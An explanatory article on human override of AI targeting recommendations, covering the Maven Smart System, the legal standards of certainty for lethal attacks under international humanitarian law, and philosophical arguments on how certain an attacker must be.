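# Human override of algorithmic recommendations in lethal targeting decisions

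## AI recommendations, decisions to strike and kinds of override

Armed forces increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to help choose targets. The software searches drone video, satellite imagery, intercepted communications and databases for people or objects that resemble military targets. Some systems also suggest a weapon or estimate how many civilians an attack would harm. A human makes the final decision. An override occurs when that person departs from the recommendation, either by holding fire when the software proposed an attack or by attacking despite a warning.

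Specialists call software of this kind an AI decision-support system. Its output may be a description (such as a flag on a vehicle in a video feed), a forecast of enemy movements or a recommended course of action, according to Blanchard and Bruun's comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025). By contrast, an autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human input, though a person may supervise it and keep the power to stop it.

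An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier can fire at once, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms nobody until a human acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun add that this distinction can blur in practice, depending on how a force deploys the system, and that over-reliance can turn the human into a passive approver. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) dispute the assumption that decision support assists human judgment without changing it. Drawing on reports of Israeli practice since October 2023, they argue that such systems now take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement.

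### The law that governs an attack

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, applies the same principles to an attack whether or not software recommended the target.

*Distinction* requires the parties to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from military objectives at all times. They may attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives such as ammunition depots.

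*Proportionality* applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A strike on a correctly identified fighter may therefore still be unlawful, for example if the fighter is at home in a building full of families.

*Precautions in attack* refers to the care an attacker takes before and during an attack. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to ..." that the target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one.

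What these duties require depends largely on the meaning of "feasible". The legal scholar Renato Wolf gives the most detailed account of how they apply to decision support in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025). He interprets a precaution as feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage. For example, giving reviewers more time per target may save civilians, but the same number of reviewers will get through fewer targets. On Wolf's interpretation, the attacker has to weigh these effects against each other and cannot dismiss the precaution merely because it has some military disadvantage. How much doubt may remain after these checks is a separate legal question.

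### One target, stage by stage

Wolf divides AI-supported targeting into stages and argues that the duty to verify covers all of them, beginning long before anyone approves a strike, because a mistake at any stage can lead to an attack on a civilian. Suppose, for example, that a state is fighting an armed group whose members wear no uniform, and that the state's software will eventually propose targeting a man who lives in a city the group controls.

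Before any software runs, lawyers and commanders have to decide whom the force may lawfully attack, which Wolf calls legal qualification. They can qualify a target individually, such as a particular bridge or commander, or collectively, by ruling that all active members of the group are lawful targets. The man in the example falls under a collective ruling, which nobody made with him in mind. Software so far seems to play no substantial part in this step. But if the ruling is too broad and includes, say, the group's civilian clerks, the strike can kill a civilian even when every later stage works correctly.

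The force then chooses how to sort people into targets and non-targets. Soldiers can do it face to face, analysts can do it by reading files, or software can propose an answer for a human to confirm. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why software should make more mistakes than people. Where it does, going back to the slower human method is a precaution, and the force has to consider whether that is feasible.

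Choosing the features is harder. Ideally a classifier would detect the fact that makes someone a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for the group, but it usually has to rely on proxies, which are traits that tend to accompany that fact. A uniform is a proxy reliable enough that in many wars between states the remaining doubt hardly matters. Where fighters hide among civilians, no single trait is reliable enough, so the software combines many weak ones. Press reports on Israeli practice in Gaza mention membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant, a new phone every few months and frequent changes of address.

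Wolf illustrates the arithmetic with invented numbers. Suppose there are ten such traits, and 90 percent of people with all ten belong to the armed group. The probability might be 80 or 75 percent for people with nine traits, depending on which one is missing, and 70 percent for people with eight. One contrary trait, such as being female in a group with hardly any women, could lower the probability from 90 percent to 0.1.

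The software scores how closely each person matches the pattern and proposes everyone above a threshold, which somebody must choose. In another of Wolf's invented cases, 99 of every 100 people who match the pattern completely are fighters, but only half of the fighters match it completely. If the force insists on a complete match, it misses half of the fighters. If it settles for 90 percent of the traits, it finds more fighters but also lists more civilians. With the same data and traits, no threshold can both find more fighters and list fewer civilians, so whoever sets it is deciding how many civilians to put at risk for how many fighters found.

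The software classifies the man in the city only after all this. His score clears the threshold, and his name goes to a human reviewer for confirmation. Wolf describes two checks the reviewer can make. One is a plausibility test, in which the reviewer looks at the proposal and some of the data behind it and asks whether it looks right. The other is to check something the software has not used. The magazine *+972* reported that the only check of the second kind for the Israeli system Lavender was whether the person was male, but its account is disputed. Wolf thinks it is unrealistic to expect a reviewer to retrace the whole classification in the time military operations allow.

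If the software classified the man from records, the force still has to find him and make sure it has the same man. It may track his phone or match faces on surveillance cameras, but both methods can introduce errors. Someone else may be carrying the phone, for example. An operator may confirm or reject this match too. This stage needs separate care, as a case that didn't involve AI shows. During the Kosovo war, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it mistook the embassy for a different building, although nobody had judged an embassy to be a lawful target.

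At the last stage, the human reviewer sees only a name with a score or a box around a shape in a video, a location, and perhaps part of the data. Weeks or years earlier, lawyers, engineers, analysts and senior commanders settled the class of lawful targets, the traits, the threshold and the examples from which the software learned, and the reviewer may never meet any of these people. The reviewer can see that the "truck" on the screen is a school bus but cannot tell that the threshold is too low. The most useful thing a human can add at this stage is therefore usually information that the software did not have, such as a fresh look at the place. This is also why Wolf wants other people to take many of the precautions earlier.

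### Following the advice, overriding it and waiting

A system can advise for or against a strike, and the human can strike or not. That gives four combinations.

| | Human strikes | Human does not strike |
|---|---|---|
| **System advises a strike** | Human follows the advice | Override to refrain |
| **System advises against a strike** | Override to strike | Human follows the advice |

In an *override to refrain*, the human declines or suspends a strike that the system recommends. In an *override to strike*, the human attacks despite a low score, a flag that marks the site as protected, or another warning from the system. A mistaken override to refrain lets a real target go, and people may die later because of it, whereas a mistaken override to strike kills or injures people whom the system had, in effect, identified as probable civilians. The table records only what happened, so an officer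 who spent an hour on the file and one who clicked "approve" without reading it end up in the same cell.

The human can also wait, since a second drone pass, a call to a unit on the ground or a newer satellite image may settle the doubt. While the strike is on hold, waiting counts as an override to refrain, but the human has not rejected the recommendation and may still act on it. The risk of waiting depends on the target. A warehouse will probably be there tomorrow, but a missile launcher on a truck may have left or fired within ten minutes.

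Few real cases fall in the lower row of the table, because many systems only nominate targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told *Newsweek* that current systems serve mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Such a system may leave a building unmarked because no sensor covered it, because the software was searching for something else, or because the building scored just under the threshold. In Wolf's example of the complete match, half of all real targets would be missing from the list. A building's absence from the list is therefore not advice against striking it. An officer who attacks an unlisted target on other intelligence, as officers did before the software existed, is not overriding the system. A decision to strike is an override only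 if the system produced an output against striking.

### The Maven Smart System

Of the systems with much public information available, the most widely used is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to use software to sort through drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes what the user sees. Maven merges many streams of data on one map; the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search live video for possible targets and mark them with yellow boxes. When the user selects a target, the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets that could hit it, listing each one's time to strike, distance and fuel needs.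 The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated these steps in public in March 2026. He described turning an object on the screen into a detection and moving it into the workflow as "Left click, right click, left click," according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Maven also contains large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that commanders can use these models to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance.

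That war gives the best measure of scale. The US air and missile campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on February 28, 2026. In the first 24 hours, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) puts at ten times what was possible before the system existed. Klare reports an April 8 White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit in the first 38 days, including more than 2,000 command and control targets and 1,500 air defense targets. The average of about 340 a day is consistent with an independent CSIS estimate, cited by Al-Monitor (2026), that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

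It is unclear how many of the 13,000 began as a yellow box. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that Stanley said the operation "leveraged" Maven to conduct its strike missions, but that the Pentagon declined to give specific examples. "Leveraged" could cover both targets that software found and ranked and targets that analysts had known for years and only looked up on Maven's map. The US military may not know the proportion itself. After an airstrike in Iraq in February 2024 that killed a student, a spokesperson told Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, that the military cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning. The figure of 13,000 therefore shows the size of a campaign in which Maven was in general use, not the number of AI recommendations that humans accepted. The role of AI in individual strikes, including the one that hit a school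 in Minab on the first day, may stay unclear.

The system's spread is easier to document. A senior Pentagon official said at a conference that about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command already had it by March. On October 1, the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorized personnel at all levels of the commands its licenses cover (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Palantir's contract is capped at nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

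On March 9, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record, a formal acquisition program with a lasting place in the budget, by the end of September. Whether the department met that deadline is unclear. In late November, Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, still referred to a directive to make the change, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the program.

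In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The older cell had more than 2,000 staff and the new one about 20, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. Much of the labor saved was data gathering. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalls that it used to take up 97 percent of people's time, leaving 3 percent for analysis. If the hours saved went into analysis, people could examine each target more closely than before, and CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigor. Feldstein's account in O'Connor suggests that the hours have gone into more targets instead. On the first day of the Iran campaign, US forces hit a target every 86 seconds on average, though many people were working in parallel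 and had presumably prepared much of the list in advance.

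## How certain the law requires an attacker to be

The law of war limits how much doubt about a target may remain when someone attacks, but it does not require certainty, which a reviewer with a minute for each name can rarely reach. No treaty expresses this limit as a number, and lawyers disagree about whether a single limit exists.

### The treaty rules on doubt and verification

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, anyone whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian." Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt about whether the enemy is using one of them for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Lawyers usually call both rules the presumption of civilian status. The attacker must first do everything feasible to verify the target, under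 Article 57(2)(a)(i), and the presumption applies to any doubt that remains.

The rule for objects covers doubt about how the enemy is using a building now, but not doubt about its future use. According to the West Point law professors Nasu and Watts (2023, *2023 DoD Manual Revision – The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*), it also leaves out objects that do not serve only civilian purposes, such as vehicles and communication facilities. The law professor Michael Schmitt and the US Army lawyer Michael Schauss nonetheless find it self-evident that doubt can bar an attack on such objects too (2019, *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*).

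About 175 states are parties to the Protocol, including the United Kingdom and France. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it. On these points they answer only to customary international law, which consists of general practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them. The duty to verify is part of custom and binds the United States, according to Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*

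Lawyers disagree about whether the presumption is also customary law. Schmitt (2023) notes in *2023 DoD Manual Revision – Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2004 that the rule on persons is customary. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) did not list it among the rules in its 2005 study of customary law and discussed doubt only in the commentary. Nasu and Watts call the question unsettled. The question matters most in wars between a state and an armed group, like the one in the earlier example of the man in the city, because the treaty rules for those wars contain no such presumption.

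"Everything feasible" means less than everything possible. Treaties define feasible precautions as those "practicable or practically possible taking into account all circumstances ruling at the time," as quoted in Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting*. In its *Law of War Manual*, the US Defense Department interprets the duty as one of due regard or diligence. The manual's examples of feasible checks include looking at the target with a surveillance aircraft and reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals, as Voss (2023) reports in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*.

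Some states expect more. Kumar lists Australia, Côte d'Ivoire, France and the Netherlands among those that require accurate intelligence before an attack, including on the locations of protected sites and the daily lives of civilians in the area. What is feasible also depends on rank. A headquarters can update an old target file months in advance, which a pilot cannot do in the cockpit. Satellite images show that a wall had separated the school in Minab from the neighboring naval base since 2016. The preliminary US inquiry reportedly found that officers had drawn up the coordinates from outdated data.

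The diplomats who negotiated the Protocol between 1974 and 1977 never settled how much doubt triggers the presumption. Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed that it should hold until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act. The conference rejected this and a similar Australian amendment. There is wide agreement that mere speculation that someone is a fighter never justifies an attack, and that some doubt does not always rule one out. Schmitt and Schauss argue that a ban on attacking whenever there is any doubt would contradict how states have always fought, and Voss knows of no authority or scholar who currently defends such a ban.

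### Four formulas in use

Courts and governments have put the permissible doubt into words of their own, and only some of these formulas are statements of law.

| Formula | Origin | What the attacker needs | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable belief | *Galić* trial judgment, 2003 | A reasonable belief that the person is a combatant | A court's interpretation of the law |
| Substantial doubt | UK military manual, 2004 | No substantial doubt after assessing the available information | The UK's interpretation of a treaty that binds it |
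| Reasonable certainty | US rules of engagement; Israeli statements on the 2014 Gaza war | Reasonable certainty that the target is lawful | An operational rule in the US; Israel presents it as part of complying with the law |
| Near certainty | US counterterrorism policy, 2013 | Near certainty that the target is present and that no noncombatant will be hurt | Presidential policy |

Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, and the Yugoslavia tribunal tried him for the sniping and shelling of the city's civilians. The judges held that nobody may attack a person when it is "not reasonable to believe" that the person is a combatant. They assessed reasonableness by the attacker's circumstances and the information the attacker had at the time, so an honest but careless belief is not enough.

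The British formula sounds more permissive, since it presumes a person to be a civilian only when there is "substantial" doubt. It also states that this rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops or preserve the military situation. Schmitt and Schauss conclude that military considerations partly determine whether a doubt counts as substantial.

US soldiers in Iraq carried cards that required "positive identification" of a target, defined as reasonable certainty that it was a legitimate military target. John Merriam, a US Army lawyer quoted by Just Security, objects that this makes reasonableness sound like a fixed quantity of proof. In his view, a senior headquarters with ample surveillance and time may have to be nearly certain, while a soldier on the ground with little of either needs much less certainty. Schmitt and Schauss add that forces sometimes use positive identification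 to impose stricter limits than the law does. Its wide use therefore doesn't prove that the law requires a particular level of certainty.

For strikes outside the United States and away from active battlefields, President Obama's policy required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be unharmed. The first Trump administration reportedly lowered the standard for the target's presence to reasonable certainty but kept near certainty for civilian safety. As Just Security points out, whether a target is present is a separate question from whether he is a fighter. An analyst may be nearly certain that a particular man is in a car but have weak grounds for thinking he is a fighter. The Obama policy left the standard for judging a target's status to subordinate military rules. A president can waive or replace such a policy at will, but not the underlying law. In Just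 Security's analysis, the law may itself require something close to near certainty in the places where the policy applied.

### Schmitt and Schauss's sliding scale

Schmitt and Schauss deny that there is one level of certainty that every attack has to reach. They argue that the law balances military necessity against humanity throughout, so that an attacker may accept more doubt when the target matters more, and less when a mistake would do more harm. They express this as an inequality, under which an attack is lawful if:

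value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > harm of a mistake × probability of that harm

The value of an attack is the value of its effect on the fighting, so destroying a communications center is worth less if the enemy has a backup. The probability of achieving that effect is the product of three things: the chance that the identification is correct, the chance that the weapon kills or destroys the target, and how far that death or destruction would bring about the effect. The probability of harm is the chance of a misidentification multiplied by the chance that the weapon works. A weapon is usually as likely to kill a civilian as a fighter, but its chance of destroying a building can vary, since a bomb meant for a hardened bunker is more likely to destroy an ordinary house.

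With a person as the target, the weapon's chance of killing therefore cancels out. Let *p* be the probability that the identification is correct, *V* the value of the effect, *n* the degree to which the death would bring it about (from 0 to 1), and *H* the harm of killing a civilian by mistake. If the person is either a lawful target or a civilian, the inequality becomes *p* × *n* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which gives a minimum probability:

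*p* > *H* / (*H* + *nV*)

Some invented numbers show how much this minimum can vary. Set the harm of a mistake at 1. If killing a senior commander is worth 4 and would fully achieve the effect, the attacker needs a probability above 20 percent. If a deputy would soon take over, so that *n* is one half, the minimum rises to 33 percent. For a low-level fighter worth 0.25, with *n* at 1, it is 80 percent. Schmitt and Schauss warn against using the formula this way, because nobody can put exact figures on these values. They offer it as a way of thinking about uncertainty, and say that competent commanders generally have a sense of how important a target is and how likely an operation is to succeed.

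Other lawyers propose more structured standards. Geoffrey Corn borrows standards of proof from US constitutional law on searches and seizures. Reasonable suspicion would be enough to attack enemy soldiers and military equipment, especially in a conventional war. Attacking an object that normally serves civilian purposes would require probable cause, and attacking a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities would require a preponderance of the evidence. For unconventional targets away from active hostilities, Corn proposes something like clear and convincing proof. Adil Haque sets a minimum for every attack on a person. The evidence that the person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that they are protected, and it must be reliable enough to support a belief. Above that minimum, Haque requires more certainty as the target's military importance falls.

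Time matters in nearly every account of the law, although it is not a separate term in the inequality. The ICRC's guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities lists the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation, and the harm an error could do to the attacker's forces or to protected people. The current US manual has a similar list that also includes the military advantage expected from the attack.

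### A planned strike and a soldier under fire

Suppose an intelligence staff has been watching a house for two weeks in a country where there is no fighting. Software has linked a man who lives there to an armed group, mainly through his phone contacts. He poses no threat to the attacker's troops, he sleeps at home every night, and the staff could strike next week as easily as today. Another week of surveillance would have little downside and might show that he has these contacts because he repairs phones for a living.

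Almost every circumstance here calls for more certainty. According to Just Security's analysis, attacking without a high level of certainty would be unreasonable in such conditions, and reasonable certainty can then mean something close to proof beyond a reasonable doubt. If the evidence stays weak, the lawful course is to override the recommendation and not attack, at least until the staff knows more.

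Suppose a soldier whose patrol is under fire from a row of houses sees a figure on a roof holding something long. The soldier has perhaps two seconds to decide and no second source to check, and if the figure is a gunman, a comrade may die while the soldier waits. The law tolerates much more doubt in this case, so the soldier may have acted lawfully in shooting even if the object turns out to be a length of pipe. But it doesn't allow the soldier to shoot someone with empty hands on the next roof just for being nearby.

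Most reviewers of software nominations work in conditions closer to the watched house. They sit in a headquarters, out of danger, and if they have only a minute for each name, the reason is often the length of the list rather than enemy action. A missile launcher about to fire is different, because people could die if the force waits. When the force creates the time pressure itself, Wolf's test of feasibility applies to that pressure too, so a commander who sets a daily quota of targets cannot simply cite the resulting lack of time as a reason to accept more doubt.

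### Whether a target's value can excuse doubt

There is a strong case for letting time pressure and danger to one's own troops affect the standard, because both limit what an attacker can find out before having to decide. Letting the target's value affect it is harder to defend. In the invented example, the formula permits killing someone who is four times as likely to be a civilian as a commander, which is difficult to reconcile with a rule that treats people as civilians in case of doubt. Yet Schmitt and Schauss accept that disrupting enemy command may justify an attack despite "a significant likelihood of misidentification."

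The main support offered for letting expected military gain affect how certain an attacker must be is an analogy with proportionality, under which a large military advantage can justify a large amount of civilian harm. But proportionality applies only once the target is lawful. The rule of distinction forbids directing attacks at civilians however much the attacker would gain, and the presumption of civilian status helps decide who counts as a civilian. If the expected gain can also settle who counts as a civilian, the presumption adds little.

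In practice, the evidence that a man is important is often the same evidence that he is a target at all. If an analyst or a program wrongly labels a shopkeeper as a commander, the label raises his supposed value, which then lowers the amount of proof the attacker needs that the label is correct. The formula discounts the value by the chance of a correct identification, but this guards against the error only if somebody can estimate that chance without relying on the label.

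Still, some states let a target's importance count. Under Norway's military manual, attackers weigh the degree of doubt against the importance of carrying out the attack, according to Nasu and Watts. Schmitt's overall position is stricter than the inequality alone. In his 2023 article, he insists that the attacker must positively conclude that the target is lawful. In 2016, he, Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman proposed that the presumption should hold at least wherever most of the evidence points to civilian status or the officer is "not fairly confident" that the person is a lawful target.

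That proposal adds the minimum level of certainty that the formula lacks. It would rule out the strike on the supposed commander at 20 percent certainty, however valuable a real commander would be. Above the minimum, the target's value could still affect how much more certainty the attacker needs. The sliding scale needs a limit of this kind to be compatible with the presumption, because otherwise it permits attacks that the presumption exists to prevent.

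### The dispute over the US manual

For eight years, the US Defense Department denied that the presumption was law. The 2015 edition of its *Law of War Manual* stated that under custom "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects," though it ruled out attacks based on speculation. The department argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and encourage fighters to hide among civilians. An earlier Pentagon report on the Gulf War had criticized a presumption for shifting the burden of establishing how a building is used from the defender, who knows, to the attacker, who does not.

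On July 31, 2023, the department reversed itself. Under the revised text, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Commanders may attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and meet their other duties to reduce harm to civilians. Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, called the presumption a legal duty in her announcement, *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). She added that the manual does not necessarily reflect the views of the US government as a whole.

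Nasu and Watts object that the new text goes further than the treaty, because Article 50(1) applies only in case of doubt, whereas the manual makes civilian status the starting point everywhere. They also emphasize that the diplomats deliberately chose "considered" over "presumed" for people. The recorded reason was to avoid confusion with a separate presumption about prisoners of war, but Nasu and Watts infer that the conference wanted something less legalistic that soldiers could apply. Schmitt and Schauss cite an authoritative commentary by Bothe, Partsch and Solf, which concludes that the change of word did not change the meaning. Nasu and Watts also raise practical concerns, such as whether a soldier may aim a weapon or measure the range to a target before overcoming the presumption.

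Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general who teaches law at Duke University, fears that requiring troops to presume people are civilians will endanger the troops. In *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (Dunlap, 2023), he imagines a young sergeant leading her unit into a hostile town. She senses danger in a crowd but presumes, as ordered, that the people are civilians, and fighters in plain clothes ambush the unit. Dunlap would rather have soldiers assign no status to anyone until they have facts, and attack only after a good-faith finding based on those facts.

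The text restricts the sergeant less than this suggests. It protects people from being made "the object of attack," so she can still take cover, keep her distance and stay suspicious. Dunlap anticipates this reply and answers that an infantry soldier is not a lawyer and may be unsure what she is allowed to do. Schmitt concedes that the word "presumption" could make some troops too cautious, and hopes that training and clear rules of engagement will prevent this. He also doubts that the change is as radical as its critics think. A 2019 Army and Marine Corps handbook already advised soldiers to treat people and objects as civilian when in doubt, though for operational and policy reasons rather than legal ones.

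Voss expects the practical effect to be limited, because the evidence needed to justify an attack seems to be the same under both versions. The old text presumed nothing about the person's status, while the new one presumes the person is a civilian until the evidence indicates otherwise. She accepts that this framing may influence how people judge doubtful cases. It could matter to a reviewer whose file contains little besides the software's nomination, because the reviewer must then decide whether the nomination is good enough evidence to overcome the presumption.

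The 2023 wording appears to still be in force. Kumar quoted it as the current manual in April 2026, and no later revision is publicly known, though this does not confirm that the text was unchanged at the end of the year. The department has lost many of the people who helped it apply such rules. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the top military lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams that worked to limit civilian harm, according to a March statement by Human Rights Watch (2026). Kumar cites a ProPublica finding that 90 percent of the department's civilian harm mitigation teams were gone. Hegseth cut the program against the advice of senior officers, but the backlash may lead to a partial restoration (Rose and Allam 2026, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*).

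### Outside armed conflict

The US manual acknowledges that the importance of winning a war often justifies actions, based on limited information, that would be "considered unreasonable outside armed conflict." Outside armed conflict, human rights law governs the use of lethal force, and it requires more than certainty about who someone is. Under the UN's 1990 principles on police use of firearms, officers may intentionally kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. The European Convention on Human Rights allows no more force than is absolutely necessary. Police therefore could not lawfully kill the man in the watched house in his sleep, even if they were certain that he belonged to an armed group.

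Which law applies is often disputed. The United States has long treated its strikes on al-Qaeda and related groups as part of an armed conflict, even far from any battlefield. Critics argue that many of these strikes fall under human rights law.

The European Court of Human Rights dealt with mistaken intelligence in *McCann and Others v. United Kingdom* (1995). In Gibraltar in 1988, British soldiers shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army who the soldiers believed were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. The three had no weapons or detonator, and there was no bomb in the car. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot. But it found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities who planned the operation had not allowed enough for the possibility that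 their intelligence was wrong.

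## How certain an attacker morally has to be

The soldiers in Gibraltar had good reasons for a belief that turned out to be false. Some moral philosophers hold that strong enough evidence makes it right to shoot, even if the target was harmless. Others hold that killing a harmless person is wrong whatever the evidence, and that good evidence only removes the blame. Philosophers also disagree about how strong the evidence has to be and whether statistics alone can be enough.

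### Weighing the two mistakes

The simplest answer treats a strike as a gamble. Let *p* be the probability that the person is a combatant, *B* the good of killing a real combatant (mainly the deaths this prevents), and *W* the badness of killing a civilian by mistake. If not striking counts as zero, the expected value of a strike is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*W*

The strike is justified only if this is positive, which means that *pB* > (1 − *p*)*W*. Adding *pW* to both sides gives *p*(*W* + *B*) > *W*, and therefore

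*p* > *W* / (*W* + *B*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad (*W* = *B*), the attacker needs a probability above 0.5. If *W* is nine times *B*, the minimum is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. Schmitt and Schauss's legal inequality has the same structure with a few more terms.

The formula also shows what a decision to strike implies about the attacker's values. To be consistent, anyone who strikes at probability *p* must think that *W* is at most *p*/(1 − *p*) times *B*. Striking at 0.95 is compatible with thinking a mistaken killing up to 19 times as bad as a successful one is good, while striking at 0.2 means thinking it at most a quarter as bad. A force that sets a threshold for its software has therefore taken a position on how much a civilian's life counts, even if nobody there worked it out.

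This view is appealing because it accounts for the harm of both striking the wrong people and wrongly holding fire. A force that waited for certainty would never shoot, and its enemies would go on to kill people whose deaths matter as much as those caused by a mistaken strike.

### Killing and letting die

Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save someone. An officer who strikes a civilian kills someone, while an officer who spares a fighter fails to save that fighter's later victims. In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), the legal theorist Adil Haque argues that weighing military against humanitarian considerations ignores this asymmetry and the one between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally. As a result, this approach would in many situations allow soldiers to intentionally kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians.

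Defenders of weighing can reply that *W* should be larger. Suppose killing an innocent person counts nine times as heavily as letting one die. The attacker then needs a probability of at least 0.9 that the target is a fighter, if that fighter would otherwise kill one person. The minimum falls to 9/19, or about 0.47, if the fighter would kill ten people, and to about 0.08 if the fighter would kill a hundred. Any fixed weight has this problem, because a large enough *B* always outweighs it.

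Haque's solution is to require at least a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant, however large the military gain. He proposes the same minimum for the law. Beyond that minimum, the required certainty depends partly on the consequences of a mistake, but it is higher than those consequences alone would suggest, because killing is worse than letting die. Except in rare cases, Haque would allow a planned killing of someone who poses no immediate threat only if there is conclusive reason to believe that the person is a combatant. This rule would forbid killing the man in the watched house, who is linked to an armed group by his phone contacts.

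Haque also asks soldiers to accept whatever personal risk is necessary to reach the required certainty. They must then take further precautions unless doing so would increase the risk to themselves substantially more than it would reduce the risk to civilians. Soldiers who cannot or will not do this must hold their fire. For a reviewer in a distant headquarters, another check usually takes time but poses no personal danger, so this part of the theory gives little support to a quick approval.

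The legal philosopher Kimberly Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, accepts a minimum but defines it by the evidence, which must make it more likely than not that the person is a combatant. She thinks relying on soldiers' beliefs causes conceptual and practical problems. She also objects that applying the distinction between killing and letting die above the minimum counts that distinction twice. Even if this is not double counting, she would give the distinction little weight, because combatants have special duties to one another.

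The point about special duties is strong when a patrol is under fire, because a soldier who holds back may fail a comrade he is bound to protect. It is weaker when the target is a name on a list and nobody can say which comrade he would threaten, or when. Ferzan's minimum, that the evidence make a target more likely than not to be a combatant, is also a low standard for a planned killing. If each target only just met it, nearly half the people a force killed could be civilians.

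The philosopher Seth Lazar (*In dubious battle*, 2018) agrees that killing is subject to special moral constraints but doubts that a fixed level of certainty can express them. He considers a standard like the "beyond a reasonable doubt" of criminal trials and concludes that it faces insurmountable obstacles. He prefers to keep using expected value and build the constraints into the values themselves. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar argues that the central tenets of simple decision theory should not put off deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the better outcome.

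One way to do this is to let *W* depend on the risk. *Risky Killing* (Lazar, 2017) argues that killing an innocent person is worse the likelier it was, when the killer acted, that the victim would be innocent. In one pair of cases, Allie, a demolition worker, hears on the radio that a sniper is firing on a crowd near the building she is about to blow up. In the first case, the radio says that the shots are coming from her building, and through a telescope she sees a man aiming what looks exactly like a rifle, so she is 99 percent sure he is the sniper. In the second, she can barely make out a figure on the roof and puts the chance that he is the sniper at 20 percent. In both cases she blows up the building and kills the man, Bruce, who was innocent and holding a camera with a long lens.

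Bruce dies in both cases, but Lazar thinks that Allie wrongs him more in the second, because acting despite a 20 percent chance that he is innocent shows how little she values his life. It also makes his survival depend more on luck, since she would go ahead whenever the chance of his innocence was that high or lower. Lazar adds that the wrong grows faster as innocence becomes more likely. Lazar (2015) uses the same reasoning to explain why killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers, even innocent ones. An attacker who kills a civilian has nearly always taken a greater risk of killing someone innocent.

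With *W* fixed at four times *B*, a strike passes at a probability just over 0.8. If the 20 percent risk of killing an innocent person itself raises *W* to six times *B*, the strike fails, because its expected gain is about 0.8*B* and its expected wrong is about 1.2*B*. There is still no absolute minimum probability, but strikes at low probabilities become much harder to justify.

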